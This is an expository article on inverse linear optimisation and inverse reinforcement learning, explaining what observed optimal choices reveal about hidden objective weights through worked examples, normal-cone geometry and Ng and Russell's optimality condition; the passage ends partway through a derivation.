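# When Observed Optimal Choices Determine the Weights of a Hidden Linear Objective

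## The problem: inferring weights from choices

Inverse optimisation is the task of working out what someone is trying to maximise from the choices they make, whereas ordinary optimisation starts with a known objective and finds the best option. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) traces the early work to geophysics, where researchers tried to estimate the structure of the ground from seismic waves. In economics, revealed preference theory takes what people buy or trade as evidence of what they want. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes this theory as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning version of the problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out that version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*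 (2000), where the task is to find the reward function behind observed optimal behaviour.

In the elementary case, the objective is linear. A principal, the person or agent whose objective is in question, chooses from a menu of options, each described by a list of numbers x, the feature vector. The principal has a fixed list of weights w, one for each feature, and values an option at w·x, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The principal picks an option with the highest value. A learner, human or machine, sees the menu and the pick on one or more occasions, but never sees a value. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* that the learner cannot fit the objective directly, because the data contain no measurements of it.

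Suppose a tenant must choose among three flats, each with a score for quiet and a score for light. Flat A scores (3,0), flat B scores (2,2) and flat C scores (0,3). The tenant's weights, which the learner does not know, are (4,3). Flat A is worth 4×3 + 3×0 = 12, flat B 14 and flat C 9, so the tenant chooses B. The table gives the values of the three flats under these weights and under four other sets of weights the learner might consider.

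| Flat | Features | Weights (4,3) | (8,6) | (1,1) | (2,1) | (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3,0) | 12 | 24 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| B | (2,2) | 14 | 28 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C | (0,3) | 9 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Doubling the weights doubles every value and leaves the order of the flats alone. The same goes for any positive multiple and for any menu, so the length of w is a matter of units, and no record of optimal choices can bear on it. Only the direction of w can matter, which here means the ratio of 4 to 3 and the two signs. (The signs do matter: weights of (−4,−3) would send the tenant to C.)

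In the last column, the tenant has weights (0,0) and is indifferent among all the flats. All three therefore belong to the argmax set, the set of options that reach the highest value, so B is an optimal choice. Since this happens on every menu, w = 0 fits every possible record of choices and explains none of them. The same problem arises when the objective is a reward that accumulates over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which deals with demonstrators who may fall short of the optimum, warns that a solver required only to find a reward compatible with their behaviour may return one that has the same value for every state and action, and so cannot distinguish good behaviour from bad.

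The consistent set is the set of all weight vectors under which every observed choice is optimal. It always contains zero, and if it contains a vector, it also contains every positive multiple of that vector. Fatemi and colleagues therefore treat it as a cone, keep at most one vector for each direction, and exclude zero by assumption. Choices identify the weights up to scale when only one direction is left, so that all non-zero vectors in the consistent set are positive multiples of each other. One observation of the tenant is not nearly enough, since weights of (1,1) also lead to B, as do many others.

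### From options to policies

Much behaviour, such as driving, is a sequence of decisions in which each one changes which decisions come next. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, a starting state (or a probability for each possible one), a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. An MDP without its reward is called an environment. A policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probabilities of several actions.

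Linear weights work in this setting too. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example, where one feature might record whether the car has just hit another and a second whether it is in the middle lane. They wrote the reward in state s as w·φ(s), with φ(s) the features of that state. The expected discounted reward of a policy π, its value, then simplifies in two steps:

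value of π = E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ]

= w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

= w · μ(π)

The first line adds up the rewards along the way and averages over chance. The weights are the same at every step and on every run, so they factor out of both the average and the sum. This leaves the vector μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, which gives the average total of each feature that the policy collects, with later amounts discounted. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for any weights, even if they behave differently.

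Choosing a policy therefore means choosing one vector from a menu of feature expectations. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) spell out this translation in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with one option for each policy. Suppose the tenant from the earlier example spends the first year searching and collects (0,0). The tenant then takes one of three actions, moving to flat A, B or C for good and collecting that flat's quiet and light every year. With γ = 1/2, the years in the flat have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the three plans have feature expectations of exactly (3,0), (2,2) and (0,3), the same menu as before.

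The menu is usually too large to write out. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so three actions in each of the tenant's four states already make 81 policies, although these yield only three distinct vectors because nothing the tenant does after moving in has any effect. Twenty states with four actions each give more than a trillion policies. Sakaue and colleagues require only a routine that returns a best option for any weights the learner supplies, and for an MDP any exact planning method will do.

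A principal could also toss a coin between two policies before setting out and follow the chosen one throughout. Abbeel and Ng show that the feature expectations of this mixture lie on the straight line between those of the two policies. For example, a fair coin between flats A and C gives (1.5, 1.5), worth 10.5 to the tenant. All such mixtures together fill the convex hull of the menu, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. For a finite MDP, the hull is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

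A policy's occupancy measure is a vector that records, for every state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that the occupancy measures of all policies form the convex hull of those of the deterministic policies. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so this hull is a polytope. Each feature expectation is a sum of the occupancy entries multiplied by the feature values. This is a linear map, and linear maps take polytopes to polytopes, so the possible feature expectations also form a polytope. In the tenant's case, the map takes a polytope in eight-dimensional space to a triangle with corners A, B and C.

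The principal never gains by mixing, because the value of a mixture is the average of the values that go into it. Some corner is therefore always among the best points, and any other point can at most tie with it. In *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, Yang (2026) describes a freight terminal whose possible feature totals have as their convex hull the rectangle with corners (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2). The total (1,2) is also possible and lies on the upper edge. It can tie for best only if the first weight is exactly zero, because some corner beats it under any other weights.

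### Three goals

A learner may want the weights themselves. Economists often do, because they hope to forecast behaviour under rules that do not exist yet. Rolland and colleagues mention a Tobin tax, a levy on financial trades. Records of how investors trade today are not enough to determine how they would trade under the tax, but knowing their preferences would help predict it. The learner needs to recover w only up to scale, because multiplying w by a positive number does not change which options are optimal on any menu.

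A learner can predict choices from familiar menus without knowing the weights. If the tenant faces the same three flats every year, a learner who has once seen the tenant take B can keep predicting B. Amin and colleagues make the same observation about a task that repeats unchanged. Abbeel and Ng rely on a subtler version, in which the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations μ′ lie within a small distance ε of the principal's, μ. For every w of length at most 1, the values of the two policies then differ by at most ε, because |w·μ − w·μ′| cannot exceed the length of w times the distance between μ and μ′. The learner therefore does almost as well as the principal in that environment, judged by the principal's own weights, even if it has inferred the wrong ones.

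Ties complicate the scoring of predictions. A learner with weights (2,1) values A and B equally, at 6, so whether it has predicted the tenant's choice of B depends on the measure. Fatemi and colleagues distinguish three measures. Set-level mismatch is the probability that the principal's pick falls outside the learner's argmax set, and it is zero here because the set contains B. Action-level mismatch is the probability that the learner's own recommendation differs from the pick, which depends on how the learner breaks the tie. Regret is the value lost by following the recommendation, measured with the principal's weights, which is 14 − 12 = 2 if the learner recommends A. The zero vector ties every option, so it has no set-level mismatch on any menu, and a low score on that measure can therefore mean very little.

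Acting well on new menus is harder than either kind of prediction on old ones. Suppose the landlord of flat B becomes unreliable, and half of the tenant's attempts to rent it end in flat C. Trying for B now has feature expectations halfway between (2,2) and (0,3), which is (1, 2.5), and is worth 11.5 under the true weights. Flat A is still worth 12, so the tenant switches to A. A learner with weights of (1,1) correctly predicted all of the tenant's optimal choices on the old menu, but it values A at 3 and trying for B at 3.5, so it wrongly recommends trying for B.

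Exact weights are not necessary here either. A learner with weights of (3,2) has the wrong ratio but still picks B from the old menu and A from the new one. Rolland and colleagues emphasise this difference between finding the reward and generalising. They give conditions under which a reward learned from several experts leads to optimal behaviour in another environment, even though the reward itself remains ambiguous. For situations with several agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly seeks only a reward that leads the other players to respond roughly as they would to the true one.

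Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turn the comparison into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) what the learner wants to compute from it. The data suffice if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Suppose f is the choice from the old menu of flats and g is the choice from the new one. Then (4,3) and (1,1) agree on f but disagree on g, so the data do not suffice. The data would suffice if g were also the choice from the old menu.

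The failure can be drastic when rewards depend on an action's outcome. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 10 and 0 for these outcomes average 5, and so do rewards of 0 and 10, so both pairs produce identical behaviour in that environment. In a new environment where the action always has the first outcome, it is worth 10 under the first pair and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give the action any expected value in the new environment. They acknowledge that much of the problem comes from letting rewards depend on the outcome, but the flats example shows that a milder version can occur even when they don't.

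A learner does better when it receives corrections. In the online version, the learner recommends an option from each new menu and then sees the principal's pick. Its total regret is the sum of w·(pick − recommendation) over all menus. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proves that if weights and options have bounded length, a learner can keep expected total regret below a constant times √d, where d is the number of features, regardless of how many menus arrive or who chooses them. The proof does not require the learner to recover w. It also does not limit the number of wrong recommendations, because infinitely many shrinking losses can have a finite sum.

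### What the learner already knows

All of this assumes, among other things, that the learner knows the features. If the learner knows the tenant's scores for quiet (3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C) but not those for light, a positive weight on quiet favours A and a negative one favours C. Only a weight of zero accounts for choosing B, so a perfectly rational tenant who chooses B looks confused. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) describes the general case, in which the learner sees only a projection of the true features and an optimal policy can appear suboptimal under every reward the learner is able to consider.

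The learner also knows the menu, which for an MDP means the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Being wrong about the menu can be worse than not knowing it. Suppose a second tenant, with weights of (4,1), prefers A, which scores 12, to B, which scores 10, but takes B because A is already gone. A learner who believes A was available concludes that B is at least as good as A, and so rules out the true weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, points out that choices reveal payoffs only relative to assumptions about the options open to people, the information they had and the way the world responds. If the model leaves out something that affects choices, its effect can be mistaken for part of the reward.

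The remaining assumption is that the principal's choices are exactly optimal. This is the least believable of the three for people, and later work relaxes it, most often by assuming only that the principal is more likely to choose better actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further, arguing that outside very narrow domains, nobody can realistically expect to eliminate either the ambiguity of rewards or errors in the model of how people choose. Still, exact optimality is very convenient because it lets us draw conclusions from choices without using probabilities. If the tenant never errs, choosing B guarantees that w·B is at least as large as w·A and w·C.

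## What one optimal choice reveals: the geometry from linear programming

Written out in terms of the unknown weights, the tenant's choice of flat B gives two inequalities:

w·(B − A) = −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0

w·(B − C) = 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

The first inequality requires w₂ to be at least half of w₁, and the second requires it to be at most twice w₁. Adding the first to twice the second gives 3w₁ ≥ 0, so neither weight can be negative. Apart from (0,0), the weights that make B optimal are therefore the positive pairs whose ratio w₂/w₁ is between 1/2 and 2. On a graph with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, these pairs fill a wedge about 37 degrees wide, between the rays from the origin through (2,1) and (1,2). The true weights (4,3) have a ratio of 3/4 and lie inside the wedge, as does (1,1).

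For any menu, when the principal picks x*, the learner writes down w·(x* − x) ≥ 0 for every other option x. The weights that satisfy all these inequalities form the normal cone at x*. Each inequality keeps the weights on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, so for a finite menu the cone has flat sides. Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. For example, a fourth flat with scores of (1,1) would add w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which already follows from the other two. In an illustration from *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2020), two of the rejected options give the same cone as the whole menu. Adding mixtures of options to the menu also leaves the cone unchanged.

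How much a choice reveals depends on the shape of the menu around it. At a corner of a polygon, the width of the normal cone is 180 degrees minus the interior angle. Triangle ABC has a sharp corner at A, so if the tenant had chosen A, the consistent weights would have filled a wedge of about 162 degrees. The corner at B is blunt, so choosing B, the compromise, leaves a narrower wedge and reveals more about the weights than choosing A, the extreme.

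A second menu can narrow the wedge. Suppose the tenant next chooses between flats scoring (4,0) and (0,3). The first is worth 16 and the second 9, so the tenant takes the first, which implies that 4w₁ ≥ 3w₂. The upper limit on w₂/w₁ falls from 2 to 4/3, while the lower limit stays at 1/2. The wedge shrinks to about 27 degrees.

Linear programming offers another way to describe the cone, which is useful when the menu has too many corners to list. The edge from A to B lies on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 6 and the edge from B to C on x₁ + 2x₂ = 6. The coefficients, (2,1) and (1,2), are the two sides of the wedge. In general, the normal cone at a corner contains every sum of non-negative multiples of the normals (the coefficient vectors) of the constraints that meet there. For the tenant,

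(4,3) = 5/3 × (2,1) + 2/3 × (1,2)

and this proves that B is optimal. No flat scores more than 6 on either constraint, so no flat can be worth more than 5/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 6 = 14, and B is worth 14. The multipliers 5/3 and 2/3 are known as dual variables. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, write the classical inverse problem in this form: find weights and non-negative multipliers whose bound equals the value of the observed choice. They also require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which excludes zero.

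### Roads and earthquakes

Inverse optimisation grew out of inequalities like these for networks. Traffic planners commonly assume that drivers take the route that costs them least, and they estimate what each road costs. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, considered what to do when drivers take routes that are not the least costly under those estimates. In one small example, an observed route includes a stretch with an estimated cost of 30, although another way between the same two junctions costs 12. Burton and Toint require the observed route to cost no more than any alternative. This gives one inequality per alternative, and there can be exponentially many. They then look for the costs closest to the planners' estimates that satisfy every inequality. The same method applies to earthquakes, where the routes are the fastest paths of seismic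 waves and the unknown costs are the times the waves take to cross each piece of ground.

Without the estimates, costs of zero on every road would satisfy all the inequalities. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, kept the prior estimate but extended the problem from routes to optimisation in general. Given a feasible solution and a prior cost vector, they look for the smallest change to the costs that makes the solution optimal. They proved that if the ordinary problem can be solved in polynomial time for every linear objective, so can the inverse problem, provided the change is measured by either the sum of the absolute changes to individual costs or the largest one.

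The recovered weights depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the learner's initial guess for the tenant's weights is (3,1), which would make A best. The smallest total change that makes B optimal is to raise the second weight to 1.5. The ratio of the second weight to the first is then exactly 1/2, which is on the edge of the wedge and ties A with B. Whenever the prior lies outside the cone, the nearest point of the cone is on its boundary. The observed choice gives no reason to prefer that point to any other in the cone.

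### A clear favourite leaves room around the weights

Under the true weights (4,3), B is the only optimal flat. Under (2,1), on the edge of the wedge, B is still optimal but A ties with it. Olvi Mangasarian published the general theorem on unique solutions of linear programs in 1979. In terms of the normal cone, an option is the unique optimum exactly when w lies in the interior of its cone, meaning that some small ball around w lies entirely inside the cone.

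To prove this for a finite menu, suppose first that x* is the unique optimum. Then the margin w·(x* − x) is positive for every other option x. Changing the weights by a vector u alters this margin by at most the length of u times the distance between x* and x. There are only finitely many margins, so if u is short enough, all of them stay positive and x* remains optimal.

Now suppose that w is in the interior but some other option x ties with x*. Change the weights to w + ε(x − x*) for a small positive ε. The margin of x* over x was zero and is now −ε|x* − x|², which is negative. So x* is no longer optimal, however small ε is, which contradicts the assumption that a ball around w lies in the cone.

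The theorem has several equivalent forms. *Probability of Unique Integer Solution to a System of Linear Equations* (Mangasarian and Recht) restates the original as a test of directions, in which a solution is unique if every possible move away from it makes the objective worse. *The Non-Substitution Theorem, Uniqueness of Solution and Convex combinations* (Lahiri, 2024) gives an easy proof of the form that matters most here, that a solution is unique exactly when it stays optimal under every sufficiently small change to the objective. So if the tenant has a clear favourite, slightly different weights would have led to the same choice, and the learner cannot determine the exact weights from that choice alone.

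A learner who knows that B was the tenant's only best flat can exclude only the edges of the wedge. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025) formalises this difference. Its optimistic problem requires at least one optimal solution to match the target, while its pessimistic problem requires all of them to match. When the target is B alone, the optimistic problem gives the whole wedge and the pessimistic problem gives its interior.

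Watching the tenant choose B again does not help, because it produces the same inequalities. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) study this situation when the records of an unchanging choice are noisy, as with a patient who logs daily meals. With K records, their estimate of the choice is off by at most 2σ/√K on average, where σ² is the expected squared size of the noise. A hundred times as many records cut this bound to a tenth. But the bound applies only to the choice. Even if the learner finds the correct corner, the cone of possible weights there is as wide as after one clean observation, and Ahmadi and colleagues report the whole cone.

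Reporting one weight vector instead can make the result look more precise than it is. An option strictly inside the feasible set is optimal only if all the weights are zero, so a noisy record that falls there needs a correction. Chan and colleagues move it the shortest distance to the boundary and return the normal of the constraint it reaches. Suppose the tenant's choice of B is recorded as (1.98, 1.95). The nearest edge is AB, so the method returns (2,1). If the record is (1.95, 1.98), it returns (1,2). A tiny error moves the answer from one side of the wedge to the other, and neither answer is close to 3/4.

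### Why more menus do not finish the job

The tenant might face a tie, which would put the weights exactly on the edge of a cone. Ahmadi and colleagues state a theorem that shows this is unlikely. For any polyhedron that does not contain a complete straight line, the optimum is a unique corner if the best value is finite and the weights are not perpendicular to the difference between any two corners or to the direction of any unbounded edge. So if the polyhedron is bounded and the weights come from a probability distribution with a density, the optimum is a unique corner with probability one.

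The proof considers the corners of the set of best points. If two corners tied for best, their difference would be perpendicular to the weights. There are only finitely many differences between corners, and if the weights are drawn from a density, the weights perpendicular to any one of them have probability zero. For the three flats, the weights to avoid lie on the three lines through the origin that pass through (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1) respectively. The theorem excludes more weights than necessary, because on the positive half of the line through (1,1), B is still the only best choice and A and C tie for second.

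It applies to policies as well as flats, because the feature expectations in a finite MDP form a polytope. But the assumption that the weights have a density can fail. A tenant may not care about light at all, and a density gives zero probability to a weight of exactly zero.

If there are two or more features and every menu has a unique optimum, the principal's choices from finitely many finite menus cannot identify w up to scale. Each rejected option has a value under w that falls short of the chosen option's value. Let r be the smallest ratio, over all rejected options in all the menus, of this shortfall to the distance between the two options. There are finitely many ratios and all are positive, so r is positive. By the argument in the first half of the uniqueness proof, every weight vector closer to w than r fits every choice. With at least two features, some of these vectors point in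 a different direction from w.

For the tenant, B beats A by 2 and C by 5, and both are √5 away, so the smaller ratio is 2/√5, about 0.89. On the second menu, the margin is 7 and the distance is 5, which gives 1.4. Any weights less than 0.89 away from (4,3) fit both choices. (With only one feature, there is nothing left to learn apart from the sign, and one strict choice settles it.)

The remaining ball can be very small. If the learner may design the menus, it can offer flats scoring (r,0) and (0,1), with r halfway between the current limits on w₂/w₁. Each choice halves the range. The limits are now 1/2 and 4/3, so twenty more choices would determine the ratio to within a millionth, and an endless sequence would converge to 3/4. The theorem rules out exact recovery from finitely many strict choices, but such choices can still approximate the ratio to any desired precision.

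Even a wide cone of possible weights is sometimes narrow enough to settle whether to keep an old choice after conditions change. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) describes a linear program with six options and three non-negative weights that sum to 1. One observed choice leaves 40.6% of the possible weights, and the choice is still good enough if it loses at most 0.005 under the new conditions. If the costs become more or less variable but keep the same averages, the loss is zero under all of the remaining weights. If the chosen option becomes 25% more expensive, the loss is anywhere from 0 to 0.088, so the answer depends on the unknown weights. At 95% more expensive, the loss is between 0.084 and 0.335, so the principal should reconsider the choice under any of the remaining weights.

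The example with the unreliable landlord falls in the middle case. Moving to A is better than trying for B whenever w₂/w₁ is below 0.8. After both menus, the ratio could still be anything from 1/2 to 4/3, so the learner cannot tell whether to recommend moving to A or trying for B.

### Ties and prior knowledge

A learner who sees ties can use them to determine the direction of the weights. Suppose the tenant's weights are (2,1) and the learner sees the whole argmax set, A and B. Since w·(A − B) = 0, the weights lie on the line through (2,1) and (−2,−1), and since both flats score higher than C, they lie on the half containing (2,1). One tie is enough with two features. With d features, the learner needs ties that give d − 1 linearly independent differences, plus one strict preference to determine the sign. The ties can come from several menus, or from a single menu if the tied options span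 a facet, which is a face with one dimension fewer than the polytope. On a cube, a tie between the two ends of an edge still leaves a quarter of a plane of possible weights, while a tie between the four corners of a side leaves only one direction.

A tie helps the learner only if the learner sees it. If a tenant with weights (2,1) takes only B, the learner gets the usual 37-degree wedge. If the tenant takes A one year and B the next from the same menu, both must be optimal, and only the ray through (2,1) is common to both cones. So repetition can help, but only when the choice changes. This inference also depends heavily on the assumption that the tenant never errs, because someone who slightly prefers B and occasionally makes mistakes could produce exactly the same record.

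Restrictions on the weights can help determine them. Suppose the tenant picks a flat scoring (2,1) over one scoring (2,2) and another scoring (1,0). The first comparison gives w₂ ≤ 0 and the second gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, which leaves a wedge of 45 degrees. If the learner also knows that nobody dislikes light, so w₂ ≥ 0, then w₂ must be zero and only the direction (1,0) remains. Ahmadi and colleagues use the same cone, written for costs, to show that non-negative weights can be unique even at a corner. The restriction leaves one direction here because the tenant is indifferent to light. If all the weights are positive and all the choices are strict, the small ball around w still contains other positive weights, so the restriction cannot rule them all out.

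A finite list of candidate weights helps more. If the learner knows that the weights are (4,3), (3,1) or (1,3), the choice of B identifies them as (4,3), because (3,1) would lead to A and (1,3) to C. The choice of B would not separate (4,3) from (1,1), but a choice between flats (7,0) and (0,8) would, since the first is worth 28 against 24 under (4,3) and 7 against 8 under (1,1). Any two different directions disagree about some pair of options, so finitely many well-chosen menus are always enough to identify the right candidate, provided the true weights are on the list.

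### Curved menus

Blunter corners have narrower normal cones. A regular polygon with n corners has a normal cone of 360/n degrees at each one, so a choice from a menu with 360 corners narrows the direction of the weights to a one-degree range. As the number of corners grows, the polygon approaches a disc and the range shrinks to a single direction. If the tenant could have any combination of quiet and light inside the disc of radius 1 around (0,0), the best choice would be the point on the edge in the direction of the weights. For weights (4,3) this is (0.8, 0.6), and weights in any other direction would give a different point. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, call the inverse problem trivial for curved sets such as ellipsoids for this reason, and regard flat-sided sets as the real challenge. Finite MDPs fall in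 the flat-sided group.

On the curve, errors in the recorded choice matter. If the learner sees the choice only to within 0.01, the direction is uncertain by a little over half a degree. If the choice is a corner, the learner can remove an error of the same size by rounding to that corner.

A menu can be well behaved in two ways, and neither implies the other. It is strictly convex if its boundary has no straight stretches, so any non-zero weights have a unique best choice. It is smooth if its boundary has no corners, so any best choice determines the direction of the weights.

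| Shape of the menu | Is the best choice always unique? | Does it always fix the direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Yes | Yes |
| Lens, the overlap of two discs | Yes | No, it fails at the two points |
| Running track with straight sides | No, the straight sides allow ties | Yes |
| Triangle | No, the sides allow ties | No, it fails at the corners |

When the objective is curved, one optimal choice can determine the weights completely, but constraints can prevent this. Suppose a principal may choose any pair of numbers x at a known cost of ½(x₁² + x₂²), and so maximises w·x − ½(x₁² + x₂²). The best choice is x = w, so a principal who chooses (4,3) must have weights (4,3). The known cost fixes even the scale of the weights. *Deciding When to Decide* gives the general version for strictly convex quadratic costs. But if neither number may exceed 2, the same principal chooses the corner (2,2).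 Although that choice is still unique, it reveals only that both weights are at least 2.

Ahmadi and colleagues give the exact condition for objectives built from several known functions. The principal minimises θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x), and the learner knows the convex functions φ but not the weights θ. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of these functions at the chosen point. If the boundary has a single outward normal there, the combined gradient Φθ must point in the opposite direction to that normal, unless it is zero. When it isn't zero, θ is unique up to scale exactly when Φ has full column rank, which means that no gradient is a linear combination of the others.

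For example, a tenant who must live on or south of a river along the line x₂ = 0 has an office at (0,1) and a child at school at (4,1). The tenant minimises a weighted sum of half the squared distances to the two places, and chooses to live at (1,0). The gradients there are (1,−1) and (−3,−1). Their components along the river cancel only if θ₁ = 3θ₂, so the office matters three times as much as the school. If we add a gym at (2,1), with gradient (−1,−1), the equation becomes θ₁ = 3θ₂ + θ₃. The weights (3,1,0) satisfy it, but so do (1,0,1), which give the school no weight. Three gradients in a plane are never linearly independent, and in general independence fails whenever there are more functions than choice variables.

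When the learner has several optimal points of this kind, each with its own normal nₖ, it can combine their equations in the matrix

S = Σ Φₖᵀ(I − nₖnₖᵀ)Φₖ

The bracket removes the part of each gradient that lies along the normal. The true weights satisfy Sθ = 0, and this equation determines them up to scale exactly when S has rank p − 1. At a corner in two or more dimensions, there is no single normal, so the result does not apply.

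### Directions in which the options do not differ

Some differences between weights cannot affect any choice from the available menus. Suppose every flat in the city has the same rent, and the learner adds rent as a third feature. Weights of (4,3,0) and (4,3,−50) then give the same choices, because the rent term adds the same amount to every flat's score. More generally, if v·x is the same for every option x on a menu, adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves the choices from that menu unchanged. This shared value can differ between menus. If every flat in a second city has the same, higher rent, the weight on rent stays unknown as long as the tenant never chooses between cities.

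The vector v can combine several features. If the options are ways to divide one hour among three activities, the features always add up to 1, so v = (1,1,1) gives every option the same value. Someone with weights of (4,3,1) then behaves exactly like someone with weights of (−1,−2,−4), who dislikes all three activities. Such a menu lies in a hyperplane of the feature space, and *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) notes that any vector perpendicular to the menu is itself a consistent objective.

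With other families of menus, the learner can find out at most the order of the weights, not their ratios. If a principal always has to take exactly two items from a list, a choice is optimal when no permitted swap of one item for another would improve it, so the choice shows only that some items have higher weights than others. Oki and Sakaue use this property for a broad class called M-convex sets, in which a choice is optimal exactly when no feasible exchange of one unit of one thing for one unit of another raises its value. Weights of (4,3,1) and (100,3,1) give the same optimal choices on every menu in this class, so even infinitely many such menus would not reveal the ratios. To reveal them, the principal would need to trade, say, two units of one thing against three of another.

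### What "degenerate" can mean

In linear programming, a corner is degenerate if more constraints meet there than are needed to define it. Suppose we add the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 to the triangle of flats. It touches the triangle only at B, where three lines now meet, one more than needed. Its normal, (1,1), already lies inside the wedge, so the consistent weights don't change. The multipliers are no longer unique, since (4,3) is now also equal to (2,1) + 2 × (1,1), but their uniqueness has no bearing on whether the learner can recover the weights. Szilágyi (2006), in *On the Uniqueness of the Optimal Solution in Linear Programming*, proves that the multipliers are unique exactly when the normals of the constraints that meet at the optimum are linearly independent.

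The word can also refer to tied optima, which do matter to the learner. Szilágyi proves that an optimum is unique exactly when it is a corner and some valid set of multipliers is positive on every constraint that meets there. In the original triangle, the weights (4,3) have multipliers 5/3 and 2/3, so B is the only optimum. The weights (2,1) have multipliers 1 and 0, and the zero corresponds to the tie with A.

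Finally, weights can be degenerate, meaning that they make every option optimal. Zero weights always do this, and so does any non-zero v that gives all the options the same value. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 excludes zero weights but not the non-zero case. In the six-option example from *Deciding When to Decide*, the three costs of each option originally added up to 1, so equal weights of 1/3 would have given all six options the same total cost and justified any choice. Multiplying the options' costs by slightly different factors, from 1.00 to 1.15, fixed this.

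## Inverse reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2010: many rewards fit, so one is selected

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, extended the inverse problem to agents that act step by step in an uncertain world. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates the problem as finding the reward that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses and a model of the environment. Russell recognised that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards remain possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the transition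 probabilities and the agent's whole policy, including the actions for states that the agent may never visit.

With twenty states and four actions in each, comparing this policy with every other policy would require more than a trillion inequalities. Ng and Russell's condition requires only 60, one for each rejected action in each state.

### The condition for an optimal policy

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let the vector R list the rewards of all the states, and let V list the values of following policy π from each state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s gives the probabilities of the next state after taking a in s. The matrix P_π takes each of its rows from the action that π chooses in that state. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, which gives the Bellman equation:

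V = R + γP_πV

Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, because it equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + … . Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by a principal who starts in s and follows π.

Now suppose the principal deviates once, taking action a and then going back to π. This is worth R + γP_aV, whereas not deviating is worth R + γP_πV. The deviation gains nothing in any state if every entry of P_πV is at least as large as the same entry of P_aV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's theorem: π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

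(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

If a single deviation raised the value, π would not be optimal. Conversely, suppose no single deviation raises the value, and take a plan that deviates from π finitely many times. Removing its last deviation cannot lower its value, nor can removing the one before that, and so on until only π remains. A plan that deviates infinitely many times cannot do better than π either, because its choices after step T change its value by at most a fixed multiple of γ^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

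When π is the only optimal policy, the inequality is strict for every rejected action in every state. An equality would mean that the principal could take the rejected action at no cost, and a second policy would then be optimal. (Two actions with identical transition probabilities always tie, because the reward here depends only on the state.)

The version with linear features needs one substitution. Let F be the matrix whose rows are the features of the states, so that R = Fw. The condition becomes

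(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹F w ≥ 0

Each row of (I − γP_π)⁻¹F contains the feature expectations of π from one starting state. The inequality therefore requires the features that the principal can expect after the chosen action to be worth at least as much under w as those after action a. Every inequality is linear in w, so the consistent set is again a cone with flat sides.

### A principal who always goes to state 3

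Suppose a principal moves among three states with rewards (0, 0.4, 1). From each state, the principal can go to any of the three, including the current one. The best policy is to go to state 3 from every state.

With γ = 1/2, a principal who stays in state 3 forever collects R₃ + R₃/2 + R₃/4 + … = 2R₃. Starting from state 1 is worth R₁ + R₃, and starting from state 2 is worth R₂ + R₃. Going to state 3 is at least as good as going to state 1 when 2R₃ ≥ R₁ + R₃, and the comparison with state 2 is similar. So the theorem requires only

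R₃ ≥ R₁ and R₃ ≥ R₂

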